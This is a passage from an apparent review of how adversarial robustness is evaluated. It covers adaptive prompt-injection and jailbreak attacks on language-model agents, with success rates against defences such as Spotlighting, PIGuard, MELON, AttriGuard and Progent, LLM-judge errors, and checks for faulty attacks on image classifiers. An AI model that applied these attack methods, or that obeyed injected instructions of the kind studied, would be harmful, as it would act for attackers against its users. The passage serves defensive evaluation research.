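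A narrower version of the claim still fits the evidence. The 2025 agents needed an expert-written plan and did worst when they had to work out why a gradient was misleading. They could replace an expert on some defences, but an evaluator couldn't count on them to do so for a given defence. Better models might remove this limitation too.

Automation also helps much more with successful attacks, which a program can check, than with failed ones. When an agent returns nothing useful, the defence may be strong, or the agent may have called a function that doesn't exist. The format of the result can also hide the difference. An agent's attack left the defence Ensemble everything everywhere with 83.7% accuracy. A developer could have published that figure as the defence's robust accuracy, although experts had reduced it to about 11%.

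Someone therefore has to find out why the agent failed. Dividing the work into four steps helps, because they can check in the logs whether the agent ever had a working function and a useful gradient. The agent's own checks aren't enough, as the gradient made from the sum of the pixels shows. Judging whether a gradient is useful takes some of the expertise the agent was supposed to replace. For language models, Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that human attackers were still often more successful than automated ones, and they asked developers to make their defences easy for people to query and examine.

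Developers are poorly suited to do this checking because they benefit when the agent fails. A reviewer or a rival group could instead run several agents on the same code for a few dollars per defence and read the logs. They could also run newer agents later, if the developers' published code still worked.

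## Whether the answer changes for language models

Language-model defences mostly target jailbreaks, in which users seek forbidden output, and prompt injections, which attackers hide in material the model reads, such as an email. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the two call for different defences. A model can refuse a jailbreak, but when it encounters a prompt injection it should ignore the attacker and still complete the user's legitimate request. Tests of prompt-injection defences therefore also measure utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the system completes. A defence that blocked everything would reduce both the attack success rate and utility to zero.

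### What differs from images

PGD changes each pixel by a small amount in a direction that helps the attack, but text consists of tokens (words or parts of words), which can't be changed by small amounts. Methods such as GCG compute a gradient for the numbers that represent tokens inside the model, then look for real tokens that lie roughly in the direction it gives. Small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects, so the attack has to test many candidates. As published, GCG takes 500 steps with 512 candidates at each, or 256,000 model runs to optimise 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable, and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text.

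Prompt injection has no perturbation budget, because whoever controls an email can write anything in it. Testers usually limit the number of attempts instead, and the result depends heavily on that limit. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks. The attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

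Success is also harder to establish than with an image classifier, where anyone can check whether an attack worked. A jailbreak succeeds only if the reply is really harmful, and testers usually have another language model judge this. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) compared such judges with a person's labels and found that they can overstate the attack success rate by up to 213%. A measured success rate can therefore be too high as well as too low. Overestimation is more likely when an attack optimises its text against the judge. Nasr and colleagues found that one of their attacks raised its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, and they checked all their reported successes by hand.

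It is easier to judge whether a prompt injection succeeded when the target is an agent. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* that a tester only has to check whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted, such as making a payment. This is one reason prompt injection provides the clearer evidence on adaptive attacks.

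### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues released their study in October 2025 and published it at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. It resembles the 2020 study of thirteen image defences, and Carlini and Tramèr worked on both. The team chose twelve recent defences to cover a wide range of techniques:

- Three add instructions or markers to the prompt.
- Three train the model on examples of attacks.
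- Four use a separate detector to screen what goes into or comes out of the model.
- Two rely on a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

Ten of the twelve tests concerned prompt injection. The twelve published defences were varied but didn't represent every kind. The team left out defences in which an agent plans its actions before reading any outside text, because the attack could not have succeeded in most of the team's scenarios.

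All the attacks repeat the same cycle. The attacker proposes a text, scores the result, selects the most promising attempts and uses them to write better ones. The team ran this cycle in four ways:

- The gradient attack was GCG as originally published, which they used on one defence.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model wrote the attempts, and training changed its weights to favour those that scored well.
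- In the search attack, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) rewrote earlier attempts without any change to its own weights. A second model rated the results from 1 to 10, and each case had a limit of 800 queries.
- In the human attack, over 500 people entered an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues exceeded 90% on most of the defences. Spotlighting, for example, marks parts of the prompt to distinguish trusted from untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, and the search attack over 95%.

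The 1% figure, however, makes Spotlighting look more effective than it is. It comes from a test on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injection, which let through only 5% of static attacks without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded in 30% of cases without Spotlighting and 28% with it, so even a static test could have shown that Spotlighting added little on that model.

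The table gives results for two models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent doing office work, using team chat and booking travel. The attack figures come from 80 cases.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack | Utility with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
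| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, so it could not have distinguished a good defence from a useless one. The search attack succeeded in 75% of cases on the undefended model. Two of the detectors did not reduce this rate, but Spotlighting cut it to 47% and PIGuard to 49%. The finding that these defences collapse therefore depends partly on the model being defended. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger attack budget would also produce high success rates on GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

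PIGuard held up best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it almost halved the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed, so some of its apparent strength may come from blocking too much.

### How far the attacks were tailored

Although the four methods are general and none was new, Nasr and colleagues chose the one they thought most likely to work on each defence and adapted it. In the reinforcement-learning attack, they changed the scoring rule to suit the defence and gave the attacking model the method section of the defence's paper. When they attacked detectors, they passed the detector's confidence score back to the search. They conclude that testing language-model defences is more like computer security, where experts often write specialised attacks by hand, than like research on adversarial images.

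Their experiments are more favourable to automation than that conclusion suggests. The choice of method largely followed the benchmark. The team used the search attack on all eight defences tested on AgentDojo, and reinforcement learning on the other four. It did not tune the search's settings, and reports that the search tried a variety of strategies without human guidance. The search was close to a generic attack, except that it kept rewriting its text in response to the defended system's behaviour.

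Tests on MELON directly measure how much an attack gains from knowledge of the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request, and treats an action that appears in both runs as a sign of prompt injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about MELON, and in 95% with full information from its paper and code. That information raised the success rate by 19 percentage points, but a developer who had run only the search without it would still have learned that MELON was weak.

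Standard attacks on image classifiers have often missed much more than this, as AutoAttack did on Ensemble everything everywhere. One likely reason is that the search on text uses no gradients, so a defence can't defeat it by masking them. But the search needs informative replies, and it would learn little from a system that gave the same answer to every failed attempt.

Zhan and colleagues matched attacks to defences more explicitly. They tested eight prompt-injection defences on 100 cases, using two small open models and an attacker with white-box access. They used GCG with a goal suited to agents against the four defences that changed only the prompt or the model's training. The other four defences added a detector, a filter or a paraphrasing step, so the researchers changed GCG's objective or procedure, or used another algorithm. All eight attacks succeeded in more than half of the cases.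 One detector flagged 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the new ones on one model and 10% on the other.

Tailoring explains only part of this increase. The original injections were fixed texts that nobody had optimised. On one of the two models, they succeeded only 9% of the time even without a defence, whereas the new attacks succeeded over 50% of the time with defences in place. Much of the gain must therefore come from optimisation itself. Running unmodified GCG against all eight defences would show how much tailoring added.

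### People as a benchmark for automated attacks

Simple algorithms find adversarial pixels far better than people do, so nobody searches for them by hand. But people can write persuasive text, so testers can use human attackers to check how much an automated attack misses. Participants in the contest watched the agent's actions as it processed their text, then revised the text and tried again. At least one person beat every challenge.

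The contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. People succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 20 (69%). A tester who relied on the search would have missed nine scenarios in which an attack existed.

A typical person may not be better than the search. Up to 500 people attempted each scenario, while the search ran only once, and its results vary considerably between runs. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Running the search several times independently, or using a newer model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, might close much of the gap.

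The contest organisers did not tell participants which defence they faced, or whether there was one. The participants succeeded by trying things and watching the response, much as the search did. This is further evidence that an attacker can adapt to a defence without first studying its design.

The share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a defence in such a contest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in one scenario, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Spotlighting is unlikely to have made the agent so much easier to attack. Participants differed greatly in skill, and some submitted the same text repeatedly, so the rate depends heavily on who took part and how often they tried.

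### How developers tested their defences in 2026

A developer can optimise new attacks against the undefended model and replay them against the defence, which goes further than testing with a published list of attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes such a test on Gemini 2.0 and labels it non-adaptive, because the attack is never adjusted in response to the defence. Two defence papers from 2026 used attacks that were adjusted in this way.

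The first is *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a defence that takes each action the agent proposes and repeats that step with the outside text altered so that the agent is much less likely to follow instructions in it. If the agent no longer proposes the action, AttriGuard blocks it. To test the defence, the team adapted the search attack of Nasr and colleagues. They gave the attacking model a description of the defence and, after each attempt, a summary of what the defence had blocked. The attack had 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases.

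| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash, static attack | Gemini, 200 attempts | Gemini, 500 attempts | Llama 3.3 70B, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% | 55.7% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 31.1% | 41.0% |
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% | not tested |
| MetaSecAlign | not tested | not tested | not tested | 24.6% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 9.8% |

This is a much better test than those in most defence papers a few years ago. The attacker knew the defence, and raising the limit to 500 attempts produced no further successes against AttriGuard. All the successes involved the same injected task, which was close to something the user might have wanted. He, Zhu and colleagues conclude that an attack's difficulty depends strongly on how the attacker's goal relates to the user's.

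The 6.6% represents four successes in 61 cases, so even under this attack the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 16%. The team also used a stricter setting of AttriGuard than in its main utility tests. This probably matters little, because that setting reduced utility by only about three points in a separate experiment on another model.

The result for MetaSecAlign is more troubling because Nasr and colleagues had broken the same model in 96% of cases, with half of their successes taking 37 queries or fewer. He, Zhu and colleagues broke it in only 24.6% of cases with 200 attempts, although their attack had more information. The two teams used different cases, and their programs may differ in other ways, but a gap of about 70 points suggests that the later version of the attack was weaker. If so, the figures for AttriGuard are probably too low as well.

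The second paper, by He, Wang and colleagues, presents RETA, which trains a model to reason about whether each action serves the user's request. The model learns from attacks written by another model, which is rewarded for variety as well as success. The team ran six adaptive attacks on RETA, and each succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases. The average success rate was 2.92% on one small model and 3.75% on another.

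These averages understate the risk from an attacker who can choose among the six attacks. The adaptive tests used 40 cases per model, so the averages correspond to seven successes in 240 runs on the first model and nine in 240 on the second. If every success was on a different case, the six attacks together broke 17.5% of the cases on the first model and 22.5% on the second. If the successes overlapped as much as possible, they broke 5% on each. Applying Carlini and colleagues' rule for images, that an input counts as robust only if it survives every attack, would give the actual percentage.

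He, Wang and colleagues also attacked earlier defences. On the first model, the most successful static attack against each defence scored 21.7% on average, and the most successful adaptive attack scored 41.8%. Adaptive attacks again did better, but by much less than in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

### Defences that restrict an agent's actions

Some defences use a program between the agent and its tools to block any action that a policy doesn't allow, rather than trying to make the model recognise an attack. Better wording may still fool the model, but the attacker has to reach the goal through permitted actions. CaMeL, one of the strictest of these systems, stopped every static attack in the AttriGuard tests. It also reduced utility on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 57.6% to 38.0%, because an agent that plans without seeing outside text can't do some ordinary tasks.

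Narisetty and colleagues argue that most published results for such defences come from static attacks and so could be as misleading as earlier results for detectors. In their protocol of June 2026, the attacker knows the policy, optimises text against the defence, falsifies labels that record where data came from, persuades users to approve an action, and looks for indirect leaks of information. The tester records attack success, utility, running costs and how often the system asks the user for approval. The last figure matters because a defence can appear strong by passing every difficult decision to the user.

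The researchers have so far applied a small part of the protocol to Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a set of permissions. A language model writes these permissions and can update them as the agent works. The researchers wrote an attack aimed at that model and ran the whole test three times. The table gives average attack success rates.

| AgentDojo tasks | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
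|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Team chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack. The adaptive figure is weak evidence because the new attack did worse on average than the standard one, which an informed attacker could have used instead. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a poor attack as much as a strong defence. Their attack was one handwritten template, which the program did not revise in response to failures. It was tailored to Progent but, unlike the uninformed attack on MELON, involved no search.

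The agent also ran on a small 7-billion-parameter model, which followed none of the injections in the office tasks even without a defence. Progent reduced average utility under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its authors work for a company that builds defences of this type.

### Whether adaptive attacks are becoming a fixed test

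Within a year, other developers had begun to reuse the search attack of Nasr and colleagues. He, Zhu and colleagues modified it for their defence, whereas He, Wang and colleagues describe six attacks, one of which is a similar search with the default settings from Nasr and colleagues' study. An adaptive attack can therefore become a standard item in defence papers, as BPDA and EOT did for images.

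A search that responds to the defence is harder to prepare for than a list of known attacks. But its attacking model, scoring method and number of attempts are fixed, so developers can still tune a defence to it. The defence might then survive only by giving the search less useful feedback or requiring more attempts than the limit allows. Nasr and colleagues warn developers against treating the attacks in their paper as a target, and they consider surviving those attacks necessary but not sufficient.

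*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* presents Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), a generic jailbreak attack that needs no defence-specific changes, as a step towards a counterpart of AutoAttack for language models. But the supporting results come from its developers' own tests, and the developers say IHO may need retraining for a target much more or less robust than the one it was trained on.

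*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, standardises the contest between attacker and defender instead of the attack texts. In each of the benchmark's 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another and revises its approach for up to 15 rounds. The attack success rate was at most 1% after the first round and between 8.3% and 19.0% after all 15.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, at 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. The ranking of the defending models changed so much between scenarios that a different selection of scenarios could have put a different model first.

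The choice of attacking model also mattered. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, though they also had three times as many attempts. Testers can add stronger attacking models as they appear, which would keep the benchmark from becoming outdated, but they would then have to retest older defences before comparing them with new ones.

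## How to tell whether a failed attack means a robust defence

Robust accuracy alone doesn't show whether an attack failed because the defence is strong or because the attack was faulty, but a tester can check the attack itself. A faulty attack often shows signs such as a loss that is still rising when the run ends, and it may fail even on a model that the tester knows to be vulnerable.

### Basic checks

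The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues include several checks that compare an attack with what must be true of any defence.

With an unlimited budget, an attack should reduce accuracy to zero. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with a photograph from another class, so an adversarial example exists, and an attack that can't find one is faulty. Raising the budget should also never make an attack less successful, because a larger budget allows every image that a smaller one does. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise plotting accuracy against the budget until accuracy reaches zero. Suppose a CIFAR-10 defence keeps 60% accuracy at 8/255 and 55% at 64/255. Changes of about 51/255 make most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, so the 55% figure isn't believable, and the 60% figure is doubtful too.

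Running an attack for longer should eventually stop helping. If doubling the number of steps fools noticeably more images, the first run ended too early. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 8/255, gradient attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but attacks on some defences have needed a million. A steady result is only weak evidence that a defence is robust, because PGD stuck on a zero gradient gives the same result after 10 steps as after 10,000.

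Black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and also has the gradients. If an attack without gradients succeeds where PGD failed, the gradients are probably misleading. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two kinds of attack on each image as well as on average. They also suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images, which should not turn up any adversarial example that PGD missed.

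If a defence makes random choices, the tester can fix them and attack again. If the attack still fails, it has some other problem that averaging over more random draws won't solve.

Carlini and colleagues call their list of checks "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some useless defences to pass every check, and they note that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences, fails some of them.

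### Indicators of attack failure

Many developers ignored this advice, partly because it was hard to apply systematically. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turned much of it into automated measurements of gradient attacks. Each measurement detects a particular failure and comes with a suggested fix.

| Failure | What the program checks | Repair |
|---|---|---|
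| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the calculation returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | EOT |
| Discarded success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that isn't one | Return the best image found |
| Unfinished search | The loss was still improving near the end | More steps or a larger step size |
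| Failed transfer | The image fools the simplified model under attack but not the real defence | A loss or substitute model that covers the whole defence |
| Unreachable error | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | A different loss |

To detect an unfinished search, the program records the best loss so far, $\hat L^{(i)}$, after each step $i$. Pintor and colleagues write the attack so that it lowers the loss, and compute

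$$D = \frac{|\hat L^{(n)} - \hat L^{(n-10)}|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)} - \min_i \hat L^{(i)}},$$

where $n$ is the total number of steps. This is the share of the total improvement that came in the last ten steps, and the program raises an alarm if it is 1% or more. If the loss starts at 5.0, reaches 1.2 after 90 steps and ends at 1.0 after 100, then $D = 0.2/4.0 = 5\%$, so the attack needs more time.

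The tester first checks ten images for missing gradients and an unstable loss, since either problem could make a full run pointless. After the attack, the program checks whether the attack found a successful adversarial example but didn't return it, stopped before its search had converged, or fooled a substitute model but not the defended one. If none of these happened and the attack still failed, the tester runs it again with no limit on the size of the perturbation, to check that it can succeed at all.

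Discarding successful images turned out to be common, as the versions of PGD in four popular software libraries returned the last image they generated instead of the best one. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which ranks implementations of gradient attacks by how effective and efficient they are. The ranking can help a tester avoid a poor implementation, but even the top-ranked implementation may not suit a new defence.

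Pintor and colleagues repaired the tests of seven defences, using 100 images for each.

| Defence | Original accuracy | After repairs | Problems in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation (makes the network extremely confident) | 95% | 1% | No usable gradient, unreachable error |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 9% | Unstable loss, discarded success, unfinished search, unreachable error |
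| Input transformations | 32% | 0% | Unstable loss, discarded success, unfinished search |
| Networks trained to disagree | 48% | 0% | Unfinished search, unreachable error |
| One check from Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 1% | Unfinished search, unreachable error |
| JPEG compression with reverse sigmoid | 74% | 1% | Failed transfer |
| Deep Neural Rejection (adds a class for adversarial examples) | 75% | 3% | Unfinished search, unreachable error |

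The repaired attack on k-Winners-Take-All still triggered two alarms. These alarms were probably correct, since the handcrafted attack of Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of versions of this defence almost to zero. Pintor and colleagues chose most of the defences they tested because they already knew that the original tests were wrong. The results therefore show that the indicators detect known mistakes, but not how often they would detect new ones.

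The indicators flagged no problems in two evaluations that Pintor and colleagues considered sound, one of an undefended model and one of an adversarially trained model. They then tested six more robust models with APGD, and the attack failed on some images for each model even with an unlimited perturbation budget. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong for at least some of these models, because an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still search the small region around that image well. One of the six was AWP, on which MAMA barely improved on AutoAttack.

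The first four repairs are fairly mechanical, but Pintor and colleagues say the last two are hard to automate. A program can therefore report that an attack doesn't suit a defence, but somebody still has to work out what to change. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a stronger attack may exist even when none of the indicators detects a problem.

### Planting an adversarial example

Carlini and colleagues advised testing any new attack on a deliberately broken model. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a model from the defence itself. They keep every layer except the last, so that whatever hinders an attack on the defence should also hinder it on the altered model. They then replace the last layer in a way that guarantees an adversarial example. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

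1. Choose random points inside the allowed region, usually 999, and one point at a corner, where every pixel value has changed by the full budget.
2. Run all the points through the layers that remain, and train a new last layer to give the corner point one label and all the others, including the original image, another.
3. Check that the new layer labels every point correctly, and skip the image if it doesn't.
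4. Run the original attack on this two-class model, and record whether it finds an image with the corner point's label.
5. Try random guesses too, to see how easy the test is.

In an invented example, an image has two pixels, each with value 100, and the budget is 8. The defence rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 4, and its next layer adds the results. The new last layer gives label B if the sum is above 212 and label A otherwise.

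| Point | After rounding | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 100), the original | (100, 100) | 200 | A |
| (95, 104) | (96, 104) | 200 | A |
| (103, 105) | (104, 104) | 208 | A |
| (108, 108), the planted example | (108, 108) | 216 | B |

Rounding makes the gradient zero, so plain PGD stays at (100, 100) and fails. The tester knows that (108, 108) would have worked, so PGD's failure on the real defence is no evidence of robustness. With BPDA, the attack ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient, so it raises both pixels and reaches the planted example in four steps of 2. A random guess succeeds only if both values are above 106, a 1 in 64 chance, so the chance that at least one of 20 guesses succeeds is about 27%.

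The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and required a score of at least 0.95. They tested the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences.

One of the other two defences had a claimed robust accuracy of 60.15%, but its developers' attack scored only 0.04. The score was low because a coding error let some layers keep updating their statistics during the attack, which changed the model's behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues froze these layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then scored 1.0, and the defence's accuracy fell to 1% or less.

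The other was a detector called ML-LOO. An attack on a detector has to pass two versions of the test, one in which the planted example gets past the detector and one in which the attack has to find an example that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector might pass the first version if the detector rarely flags anything, but it should fail the second. ML-LOO's original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a new attack that also matched the internal values of an ordinary image. It scored 0.99 and cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

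Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the developers had given it the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this error because the altered model never makes mistakes on the original images. In the other, the planted example was so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

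Four of the stronger attacks that broke these defences also failed the test. A low score therefore means that an attack may be missing adversarial examples, even if it has found enough to break the defence. A high score shows that the attack works on the layers the test kept, but the attack may not find the same share of real adversarial examples as of planted ones. All thirteen original evaluations were flawed, so the study gives little evidence of how often the test would reject a sound evaluation.

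The standard test works only for defences whose last layer is linear, as it is in most networks. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it for two defences with other designs and encourage developers to write their own versions. Testers may therefore have to study a defence before they can check the attack on it.

### What automatic warnings miss

AutoAttack's warning about Square Attack automates one of the basic checks. Croce and colleagues set it to appear when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images on the full CIFAR-10 test set) beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. In 2021, k-Winners-Take-All was the only model RobustBench had marked for this reason. AutoAttack also warns when a model breaks RobustBench's rules, for example by being randomised.

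The first warning appears only if Square Attack succeeds. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) describes a defence that withstands both Square Attack and the gradient attacks. They put a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier, and trained it with a very small learning rate for at most one pass through the data. Every part of the model was differentiable, but PGD with 50 steps and five restarts reduced its accuracy by only a few points. A variant of BPDA succeeded nearly every time.

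Square Attack was partly effective against a single model of this kind, so the warning could have worked. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such models and chose one at random for each query, and Square Attack failed against this defence too. On CIFAR-10, a version with adversarially trained classifiers kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an attack designed for the defence.

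AutoAttack gave a warning that the defence was random, but Boytsov and colleagues found it easy to miss. AutoAttack also recommended its version for random defences, which contains only gradient attacks and so can fail for the same reason. Holding the random choice fixed, as Carlini and colleagues advise, would have left a single model on which Square Attack had a better chance of exposing the problem.

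Developers can also make a model random by accident. In PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, a model left in training mode may keep switching off random neurons, which makes it behave much like a random ensemble.

### Certified lower bounds

All of these checks concern the upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate, which is a proof that a model resists every allowed change to a particular image, raises the lower bound. Suppose a tester can certify 40 of 100 images, and 55, including those 40, survive every attack tried. The true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%, and 15 images remain undecided. If a better attack succeeds on five of them and a better proof covers the other ten, the two bounds meet at 50%.

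In practice the bounds are usually far apart. Many methods compute the range of values each neuron could take but don't track how the neurons depend on each other. For example, a pixel may vary from 92 to 108, two neurons may both copy it, and a third may subtract one copy from the other. The third neuron's output is always 0, but a method that treats the two copies as unrelated computes a range of −16 to 16. Such errors add up over many layers, and the method fails to certify images that are in fact robust.

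According to Croce and colleagues, the problem is worst when the developers didn't train the model for certification. Such training narrows the gap between the two bounds, which nearly met for the MNIST model in AutoAttack's original test. But Zimmermann and colleagues note that certified defences aren't yet as robust as adversarial training. A developer therefore often has to choose between a weaker model with a proof of robustness and a model that seems stronger but has no proof.

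A certificate also applies only to the images checked and the stated budget. Carlini and colleagues point out that it proves nothing about other images, which are the ones a deployed system will have to classify.

### Claimed breaks that are invalid

Testers can also make a defence look weaker than it is, for example by going outside its threat model. If a defence's designers claim that it resists changes of up to 1.5 in the ℓ2 norm, adversarial examples with larger ℓ2 changes don't refute the claim, even if those changes are small in the ℓ∞ norm. Carlini and colleagues add that such examples may still show that the defence has little practical value.

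DEEPSEC, an early benchmark of attacks and defences, both underestimated and overestimated robustness. Croce and colleagues, citing a critique by Carlini, report that it used excessively large changes and tested defences under threat models they weren't trained for, which made them look too weak. It also averaged the results of different attacks instead of taking the worst result for the defence, which made defences look too strong. If one attack fools a model on 90% of images and two others on 15% each, the average is 40%, but an attacker would use the first.

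Invalid breaks of image classifiers are fairly easy to detect. If the attackers publish their altered images, anyone can measure the changes and run the defence on the images, several times each if the defence is randomised. This would have exposed the error in the first published attack on Ensemble everything everywhere.

With language models, the error may be in the scoring. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that language models acting as judges don't reliably measure adversarial robustness. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that their ranking depended on how it measured success. It concludes that nobody should publish such a ranking without first validating the judge.

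### Carrying the checks over to language models

An unlimited budget guarantees success against an image classifier because an image that fools it certainly exists. But there may be no prompt that makes a language model produce a particular harmful answer, so an attack can fail without being faulty. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) raised this problem, noting that even unlimited attacks on language models needed much manual effort to succeed at the time.

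Running the attack on the same model without the defence is a reasonable substitute. If the attack also fails on the undefended model, its failure on the defended one gives no information about the defence. Nasr and colleagues' static attack on GPT-5 Mini fails this check, while their search attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro passes it.

Testers can also check whether extra attempts keep raising the attack's success rate. Extra attempts stopped helping against AttriGuard, which is mildly reassuring. They were still helping against Claude Opus 4.5 at a hundred attempts, so the published figures don't show what a more persistent attacker could achieve.

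Comparing black-box and white-box attacks is less useful for language models, because gradient attacks on text are unreliable and a black-box attack may do better even when nothing is masking the gradients. Certificates are also less useful. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* argues that the gap between certificates and attacks is even wider for language models, because of the models' size and the complexity of natural language.

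A tester could try to plant an adversarial example in a language model by training it to obey whenever a secret phrase appears. But if the phrase were arbitrary, even a good attack would have almost no chance of finding it. To provide clues, the model would have to respond more strongly as the prompt got closer to the phrase, and the tester would have to show that attackers get similar clues from real weaknesses.
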